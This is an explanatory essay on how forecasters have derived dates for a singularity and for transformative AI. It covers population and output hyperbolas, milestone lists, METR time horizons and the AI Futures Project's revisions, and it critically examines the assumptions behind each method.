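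The assumed mechanism, that more people always means faster growth, failed because fertility fell. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, attributes this mainly to rising living standards, which gave people "more highly preferred things to do than having children". He adds that only China, with about a fifth of the world's people, had imposed birth control nationwide by law. If he is right, birth rates fell mostly without the control mechanism that von Foerster wanted.

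The error range of 5.5 years did not allow for any of this, because it describes only how precisely the data determine the date if the equation is correct. Even that precision depends on the exponent. According to the tutorial, a doomsday in 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. Yakovenko recounts that in 2001 the physicists Johansen and Sornette tried the years 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three are close enough to 1 that the data available then could hardly rule any of them out.

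Von Foerster and colleagues had offered a different argument for trusting the date. They wrote that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This convergence suggests that one curve fitted a long stretch of history, but it is not evidence that the curve will keep fitting. More recent data also cast doubt on the convergence itself.

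### A different date for every era

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the exercise with population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. The singularity is the date when that line would reach zero, and any departure from the hyperbola shows up as a bend.

Yakovenko found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period. Population growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE and then slowly accelerated. The hyperbola that fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year rose about fourfold relative to the old trend, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A hyperbola fitted to the data from 1700 to 2000 gives a singularity in 2030, close to the 1960 result. After 2000, the data depart from this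 curve and no longer trend toward a singularity.

A forecaster using Yakovenko's curve in 1700 would have put the singularity eleven centuries later than one using it in 2000. The earlier forecaster could not have foreseen steam engines from the population figures before 1700. The eleven-century difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years. The two analyses use different data and formulas, but that is a reason for caution, since the choice of formula can apparently move the answer by a thousand years.

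Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak. His formula near the peak is

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is a constant that he fits to the data. Far from 2030 this is almost the same as the hyperbola, but the added 32² keeps the denominator from reaching zero. He predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

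The predicted fall comes from the formula's symmetry, since there are no data from after the peak to support it. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier rounded off the same hyperbola so that population levels out. Yakovenko reasonably objects that Kapitza's version doesn't match the timing of the slowdown, but ruling out one alternative doesn't establish his own formula. His predicted peak is also only about 170 million people above the 2023 population, a gap that growth of 1% a year would close in about two years.

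### Lists of evolutionary milestones

Kurzweil's 2005 book includes charts of turning points in the history of life and technology that come at ever shorter intervals. One chart uses a list of 27 milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. The list begins with the origin of the Milky Way and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history with mathematical models, turned each gap into a rate. If the next milestone comes 100 years later, for example, the rate is one hundredth of a milestone per year. Korotayev then found the hyperbola that best fits these rates:

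rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

According to this formula, milestones came roughly once a millennium 2,000 years before 2029 and roughly once a century 200 years before it. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential and had not calculated a date from it. The 2029 date happens to match his date for human-level AI, which he reached by another method.

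Korotayev repeated the analysis with a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently of Modis and from different sources. The best-fitting date was 2027, and von Foerster's date rounds to the same year. Panov's own method had given 2004.

Despite the agreement between 2027 and 2029, the close fit is weak evidence for the date, because most of the milestones are so old that a few decades make almost no difference to the rates predicted for them. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2045 would change the predicted rate by less than 0.2% at the invention of agriculture and by 17% in 1950. The choice between 2029 and 2045 therefore depends on the last few entries in the list, which historians have had the least time to judge.

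The choice of milestones may also produce the singularity. Suppose that someone writing in 2000 lists events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years earlier, because recent history is better documented and feels more eventful. The gap after each event is then half the time from that event to 2000, so the rate of events at year t is exactly 2/(2000 − t), a hyperbola with its singularity in the year of writing. Someone who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. Modis's entries roughly follow this pattern, since each is on average about 2.3 times closer to 2000 than the one before it. Two people who chose events this way around the same time would get similar dates even if they shared no sources.

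Clearly, more changed between 1900 and 2000 than between 900 and 1000. But a list compiled by judgement can't separate real acceleration from the compiler's perspective well enough to give a year. Modis notes that his dates are generally averages of clustered events, which adds more room for judgement. Korotayev admits to "lots of complaints" about how both men selected and dated their milestones. He took the lists seriously because the curves fit them so closely, but the fits would also be close if both men shared the same habits in choosing milestones.

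Korotayev interprets 2029 as an inflection point, around which change stops speeding up and starts to slow down, and does not expect a singularity then. His precedent is population growth, which began to slow several decades before von Foerster's date. He thinks the slowdown in technology and the economy has already begun.

Modis reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that every natural exponential is the early part of an S-curve, whose growth depends on both its current size and the room left below its ceiling. The two curves look alike at first, but by the time the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, they differ by about 15%, which he considers large enough to notice. The S-curve can then grow only about sevenfold. He thinks a trend that is already transforming society has probably reached this stage, so it cannot grow another millionfold.

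Modis has also tested the milestone trend against later events. In 2012 he pointed out that the exponential version required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances that includes AI. Korotayev's formula, if extended, also predicts too many milestones, with about five new ones between 1995 and the start of 2026.

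Modis chooses the events on his list without written rules, and someone else might add deep learning or gene editing. Still, it would be hard to find five events since 1995 comparable to agriculture and the steam engine, so this test counts against the accelerating curves.

It is weaker evidence for any particular S-curve, because a ceiling can be as hard to estimate as a singularity. Modis fits an S-curve to twentieth-century population data, and the curve flattens during this century. When he fits the data since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around 2700. He gives that figure an uncertainty of up to 75% and says forecasts for such distant dates are closer to fiction than to science.

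### World output with chance added

David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. He thought output measured humanity's capacity to innovate better than population did. Output also kept growing strongly after fertility fell, as people became richer instead of more numerous.

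His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, an estimated four million people times a subsistence income of $400, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early figures are largely population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income. The series therefore does not independently confirm the population curve for most of history.

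A smooth, hyperbola-like curve that reaches infinity in 2047 fits these figures very well. On the curve, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, a prediction that people can check ten years earlier. Output would have to grow by an average of about 11% a year from 2019 to reach that level. Between 2000 and 2019, it doubled, growing by an average of 3.7% a year.

Roodman then added randomness, for three reasons. Plagues, wars and inventions have pushed the economy off any smooth path, and each shock affects what comes after it. A model with randomness can also handle very unevenly spaced data, which he needed because his first two data points are 5,000 years apart and his last two are nine. He also hoped randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

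In his model, the expected growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, and random shocks push actual growth above or below it. After fitting the model to the whole series, he simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. In one of the first twenty runs, output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median date of explosion was 1527.

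Starting from the actual output of 2019 narrows the 95% range to between 2031 and 2063, and the median becomes 2047. The model's randomness did not remove the infinity, though he had hoped it might. The calculated chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

A probability that small is a good reason to distrust the equation. Roodman's simulations account for random events and for imprecision in the fitted numbers, but not for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong. Even a 1% chance of that would matter far more than the two sources of uncertainty he included.

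Roodman also tested his model by fitting it only to the data before each of the later points, then finding the actual figure's percentile among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, so the model had underestimated the growth of the industrial era. The four points since 1990 were all low, because growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implied. These recent errors matter most for the date, since they all point towards a later explosion or none.

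Roodman calls the model the best statistical description of world economic history that he has seen, but suggests that this distinction is worth little. He doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast. He takes the exercise to show that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), shows that the infinities disappear if the model includes natural resources that the economy can affect. An explosion can then end in a collapse. He concludes that the range of credible futures is wide.

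Roodman's 2026 version of the paper presents the model as an outside view, meaning a forecast from historical base rates. He contrasts it with the inside view that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. This is a sensible use for the model, because twelve thousand years of acceleration are a reason not to be certain that growth will stay steady, even if they can't be used to date a singularity.

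### Why the acceleration stopped

Roodman's low results since 1990 are part of a longer pattern. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. In his explanation, growth accelerated earlier because, for most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. The acceleration ended once families responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, because extra output then no longer produced extra people.

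If this explanation is right, advanced AI might restore the feedback loop, because output could buy more machines that do the work of researchers. Growth might then follow something like the old curve, but there is no reason to expect the same singularity date. The new date would depend on when such machines arrive, and earlier records of population and output contain almost no information about that.

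The economist William Nordhaus instead looked for signs in economic data that a singularity is approaching. Two of these should appear if machines become good substitutes for workers. The share of income going to the owners of capital should rise as the share going to wages falls, and productivity should accelerate because the number of workers no longer limits growth. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

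Davidson's finding of constant growth per person supports the same conclusion about productivity. The capital share is harder to interpret, because it can also rise when companies gain the power to charge higher prices. Neither sign gives a date, but both let forecasters test the mechanism directly, as the population growth rate did when it began to fall in 1968, more than half a century before von Foerster's predicted doomsday.

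## How are dates derived from current trends in AI?

Forecasters have used trends in AI to estimate when machines will be able to do the work of researchers. Some estimate how much computing it would take to train such a machine and when a developer could afford it. Others measure how long a task today's systems can complete, then extend the trend.

### From the brain to a training budget

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out the first method in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Kurzweil had estimated the computing needed to run a finished mind, and Cotra estimated the far larger amount needed to train one.

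She assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, which was her lowest "anchor". Her highest was the roughly 10⁴¹ operations performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She based several estimates between the two on how neural networks learn. A larger network needs more training examples, and each example takes more computation if the network has to work for weeks, rather than seconds, before it gets feedback on its performance.

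Cotra gave each anchor a probability and then asked when the richest developer could pay for that much training. The amount a developer can afford grows as chips get cheaper, algorithms get more efficient and budgets rise. If, for illustration, each trend alone doubled that amount every two and a half years, the three together would double it every ten months and multiply it by ten every 2.8 years. Crossing the 17 powers of ten between the lowest and highest anchors would then take 47 years. Her date therefore depended heavily on how she spread her probability over the anchors, which no experiment could settle. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

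The lifetime anchor, taken literally, has since turned out to be too low. Google used more than 10²⁴ operations to train PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022, and nothing like an industrial revolution followed. This doesn't rule out the higher anchors.

Later models kept Cotra's idea of a compute budget but no longer based it on biology. The AI Futures Project's model still tracks "effective compute" (training compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms), but it sets the amount required by extrapolating from what AI systems can already do. This was hardly possible in 2020, when they could do very little of the relevant work. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s.

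Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and her views have changed a lot. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her in November as thinking that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She qualified the claim with "naively" and asked for far more and better evidence.

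### How METR measures a time horizon

Most current extrapolations rely on METR's measurement of a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model usually finishes several times faster than the human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to attempt each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If no reliable time is available, METR uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality testing. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating.

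The next step is to fit a curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR uses a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h/4^(1/β). If β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. With the same β, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of under five minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

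"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can differ widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results across runs on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the task. Someone who already knows the code would be quicker, so METR advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. A horizon measured on one kind of work doesn't carry over to others. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. If horizons double every four months, a tenfold increase takes about 13 months.

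### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters estimate a doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. For example, using just two points from METR's January 2026 table, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes and its Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 113 days.

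The estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete depends on the trend's starting year. METR got 196 days using all models since 2019, 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using models since 2024. In the AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a current doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

In September 2026, the last model on METR's chart was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out on 7 April 2026. METR put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from 16 hours to a work-month (about 167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a work-year (about 2,000 hours) takes 7.0.

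The dates in the table below come from multiplying those doublings by each doubling time and adding the result to the release date. For 80% success, the starting horizon is 3.2 hours, a fifth of 16 hours. That ratio is an assumption, not METR's measurement for this model.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Work-month | Feb 2027 | May 2027 | Jan 2028 |
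| 16 hours | Work-year | Dec 2027 | Aug 2028 | Jan 2030 |
| 8.5 hours | Work-month | Apr 2027 | Sep 2027 | Jul 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | Work-year | Mar 2028 | Nov 2028 | Jun 2030 |
| 55 hours | Work-month | Aug 2026 | Oct 2026 | Feb 2027 |
| 55 hours | Work-year | Jul 2027 | Dec 2027 | Jan 2029 |
| 3.2 hours (80% success) | Work-month | Aug 2027 | Mar 2028 | Apr 2029 |
| 3.2 hours (80% success) | Work-year | Jul 2028 | May 2029 | Apr 2031 |

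The forecast date for work-year tasks depends most on the doubling time. Lengthening it from 89 to 196 days delays the date by two years if the starting point is 16 hours. With a four-month doubling time, starting from the bottom of METR's interval instead of the top delays the date by 11 months, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays it by nine. For work-month tasks, the doubling time and the starting point matter about equally, because a difference in pace builds up over fewer doublings.

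These calculations all start from a value that METR considers unreliable. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A logistic curve locates the 50% point well only if there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that point, and a model that succeeds at nearly everything leaves few failures to fit. The true horizon could be well above 16 hours, which would make every date in the first two rows earlier.

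Changing the tasks alone can change a model's score. GPT-5 scored 137 minutes on METR's original suite and 214 minutes, over 50% higher, on the larger suite introduced in January 2026. METR then found a mistake in its curve-fitting, and correcting it in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. These shifts equal only one to three months of progress at current rates. The ceiling on the tasks is a bigger problem, and METR has not solved it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November, and the rest of the title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

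METR's tasks may also be too clean. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam extends this argument using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. He finds that the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

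If Naam is right, the doubling time is wrong as well as the starting point. A constant gap between tests and real work would delay a date by a fixed number of doublings, as in the 80% rows above. A widening gap means the real doubling time is longer, and the table shows how much later that makes the date. His evidence covers a few months and leaves out Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, so it is too early to estimate the longer doubling time.

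### The milestone in AI 2027

Like Kurzweil's price curve, METR's trend has no natural endpoint, so the forecaster has to say which horizon would amount to the event of interest. For *AI 2027*, the first such event was a superhuman coder, which is slightly stronger than what the AI Futures Project now calls the Automated Coder. The scenario's AI systems then speed up research, and the intelligence explosion follows.

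Small changes of judgement about the required time horizon can move the date by months. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three work-years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. From the assumed 3.2-hour horizon of April 2026, reaching three work-years takes 10.9 doublings, or five years at the old pace. Reaching one work-year takes 9.3 doublings, or just over three years at the new pace. Together, the changes bring the date forward by nearly two years, with 16 months due to the faster doubling and six to the lower requirement.

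Those simple calculations give April 2031 before the change and May 2029 after it. Kokotajlo's published medians were earlier, at late 2029 and then mid-2028. His model lets the doubling time change, because the horizon can grow faster than exponentially and AI can speed up the research that produces better AI.

### Growth faster than exponential

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the task length AI can handle takes 10% less time than the one before. The reasoning was that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, but someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. An AI that could do everything people can do would also have no upper limit on task length, and an exponential curve never reaches that point.

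A curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking by the same percentage closely resembles von Foerster's hyperbola. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

The data are consistent with either curve. METR's horizon for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is 3.5 minutes. An exponential through that point and 16 hours in April 2026 has a doubling time of 4.5 months and reaches a work-year in November 2028. A curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before can pass through the same two points, but its next doubling after April 2026 takes only 2.7 months. It reaches a work-year in June 2027 and becomes infinite in July 2028, before the exponential reaches a work-year.

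METR compared such curves using models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. It also rejected a logistic curve, the S-curve that Modis favours, because growth showed no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. The comparison predates the fast readings of 2026, but a forecaster who prefers shrinking doubling times is still relying more on the argument about skills than on the data.

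In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the timelines model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of his objections was that the faster-than-exponential curve gives a near date almost regardless of the starting horizon. The curve just described takes 14 months to go from 16 hours to a work-year. If AI systems in April 2026 had been able to manage only one-second tasks, the same sequence of doublings would have taken 25 months. Because the starting horizon changes the date so little, the forecast doesn't use much of METR's data. Titotal also found that the curve fitted past progress poorly, and that a published graph didn't show the curve used in the code.

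Lifland accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but defended the idea that growth in the horizon should eventually speed up. His defence is partly convincing, because someone looking at one-second machines would not have assumed a 2.7-month doubling time. The example holds that figure fixed when a sensible forecaster would change it. But the forecast then depends mostly on the current doubling time, and shrinking each doubling by a guessed percentage makes any error in that time hard to detect until the explosion is due.

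The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of the year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. The main reason it gave was that the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In the group's August update, Lifland recalled that the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. He had added time for mistakes he couldn't yet identify and was glad he had.

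### Why the title said 2027

When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but it was neither his median nor Lifland's. Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

A detailed story has to follow one path. On AXRP, Lifland described a trade-off between making the scenario plausible and including specific claims, which are useful to work through even when each is unlikely. The obvious choice is a path near the peak of the distribution, which for AI dates comes well before the median because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. Lifland's August 2026 forecast shows this skew. He gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Half of his probability therefore falls within a little over three years, with the rest spread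 over four decades or more.

### Dating the coder by its usefulness

By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how fast the trend should bend upwards. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's engineers.

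In their simple version, they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's three inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 from an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028.

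The first input, uplift, is difficult to estimate. An experiment that METR published in February 2026 found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported an average of 4. Using 1.2 in the formula moves the date to May 2029, while using 4 moves it to September 2027. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between the experiment, which probably understates the uplift, and the survey, which probably overstates it.

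The growth rate also comes from staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 would have doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The estimated growth rate is still reasonably accurate if employees always exaggerate by the same factor, but not if their enthusiasm has been growing.

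A third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have and extends the curve to that level. This is the least direct of the three methods because price cuts or a shift of computing towards paying customers could change revenue without any change in the AI's ability.

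Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him almost the same date. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but one person chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledged that its members might have unintentionally steered towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own values. The three authors' medians were over two years apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

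### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, all of them moved again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. A company reaches this milestone, which comes after the Automated Coder, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to outdo top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

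| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The trigger was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company. The group calculated from the assessment's findings that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical pace. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

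The group then derived dates in several ways. It got July or September 2027 by extending the recent growth of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is automated. Using staff reports of how much AI raises their productivity, it got mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from the full model, after the group discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7.

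That last result deserves the least weight. When a model has given an observation less than a 4% chance, keeping only the runs that match it leaves the most extreme settings. Those settings might be correct, or the model's structure might equally be wrong in some way, in which case the remaining runs can't be used to predict next year. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The date also moved later when they required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well, because that is a slower rise than the model's fast runs usually show.

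Several of the other methods depend on figures from one company over roughly one year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. Outsiders can't check the most important of these figures. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, so the redactions make those conclusions harder for the public to test but not necessarily less sound.

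The economist Karthik Tadepalli had written approvingly about METR's report but became uneasy about what people were inferring from it, as he explains in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for AI that beats experts at everything mostly think the delay will come after that, for example because data from other fields is slow to collect. METR's evidence does not address this later delay. He also suspects that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from having more computing for experiments, which would reduce the share due to AI.

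His first point separates the two forecasts in the November update. A reader can accept that AI researchers are likely in 2027 and still think the 35% to 65% for the later milestone is much too high. People who take short timelines seriously disagree even about the earlier milestone. In TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and wrote that he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

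The forecast changed quickly. In August, Lifland gave an easier milestone only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. If METR is right, the new evidence was strong enough to justify a change. But a median that can move by more than two years in three months was never known to within a few months, and the next report could move it back.

### Research projects, targets and pauses

Other forecasters have extrapolated current trends directly to the automation of research. In September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

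METR's trend leads roughly to AI completing months-long tasks by July 2028. If "months-long" means three work-months, or 500 hours, the time horizon must double every 5.4 months to grow from 16 hours to 500 by then. At 80% success, starting from the assumed 3.2 hours, it must double every 3.7 months. The first rate is slower than the recent pace, and the second is slightly faster than the four-month doubling that Kokotajlo uses. The date is therefore a fair extrapolation for software-like tasks, but whether it holds for research depends on how much AI performance differs between clean and messy tasks.

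Opinion about such tasks has shifted quickly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considered 80% reliability on one-month tasks unlikely by the start of 2028, and doubted that full automation of AI research would quickly follow. The same kind of extrapolation in the table above now puts that reliability between August 2027 and April 2029, so it could arrive before or after the start of 2028. A longer time horizon doesn't settle whether full automation would quickly follow.

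OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target rather than a forecast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by then. OpenAI attached no probability to the date, can move staff and computing to meet it, and will have a large say in whether a given system counts. The target is some evidence of what people with inside knowledge consider achievable, but a company can reasonably set a target that it expects to miss.

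Companies can also decide to go slower, and in 2026 some did. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training them again and would resume only when confident of additional safeguards. Such pauses delay AI milestones, but they don't count against the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume no deliberate slowdown. If a Superhuman AI Researcher appears in mid-2028 after a year of deliberate delay, the November forecast might still be right, but testing it would require estimating how much of the delay was deliberate.

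Pauses can also distort the trend that forecasters extrapolate. If they fit a doubling time to a year that includes pauses, it will be longer than the technically feasible doubling time, and a forecast that assumes no slowdown would then give too late a date. Delayed releases have a similar effect because METR's public chart includes only public models. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. METR attributes the acceleration it found to internal systems like these.

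## What would it mean to multiply intelligence, and what has been measured?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as they used to, a multiplier it got by dividing one speed by another. Kurzweil's prediction that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" is also a multiplier, but it makes sense only if someone can measure minds on a scale that permits division.

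### Which scales permit ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement by the arithmetic they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. The runner in third place did not take three times as long as the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, as length and elapsed time do, so "twice as long" stays true in any unit.

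"Ten times the IQ" has no meaning, because IQ is a standardised rank. Test designers compare each person's result with those of other people of the same age, then convert the rank into a score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people. If everyone alive took the test, the person who came first would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 1,000, ten times the average, would mean coming first among roughly 10⁷⁸⁴ people, but we could not infer from that rank what such a mind could do.

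The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, is an interval scale, so ratios between its scores are not meaningful. Epoch AI fits a statistical model in which an AI's success on a benchmark depends on the gap between the AI's capability score and the benchmark's difficulty score. Adding 100 points to every score would leave those gaps unchanged and fit the results equally well. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so GPT-5's score is 15% higher. If Epoch had assigned them 30 and 50, GPT-5's score would be 67% higher on the same test results.

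Differences between scores on the index can still be compared. A company whose models gain 30 points a year is improving twice as fast as one whose models gain 15, regardless of where Epoch sets the zero. METR's estimate for Anthropic is legitimate because it compares two rates of gain. This requires a point to mean the same thing for weak models as for strong ones, an assumption of the statistical model that is hard to test.

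Speed and METR's time horizon both have a true zero, so ratios between their values are meaningful. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, about 270 times longer. But this ratio compares task lengths, not intelligence. An employer who trusts one person with a year-long project and another with an hour-long one doesn't conclude that the first is 2,000 times more intelligent.

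### Kurzweil's millions and Son's ten thousand

Early in his 2024 book, Kurzweil applies large multipliers to four different things. He writes that merging with AI will give people "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us", and that during the 2030s the nonbiological parts of the mind will provide thousands of times more "cognitive capacity" than the biological parts. He predicts that by 2045 people will have extended their "minds" many millions of times, and a few pages later he applies the same factor to "our intelligence".

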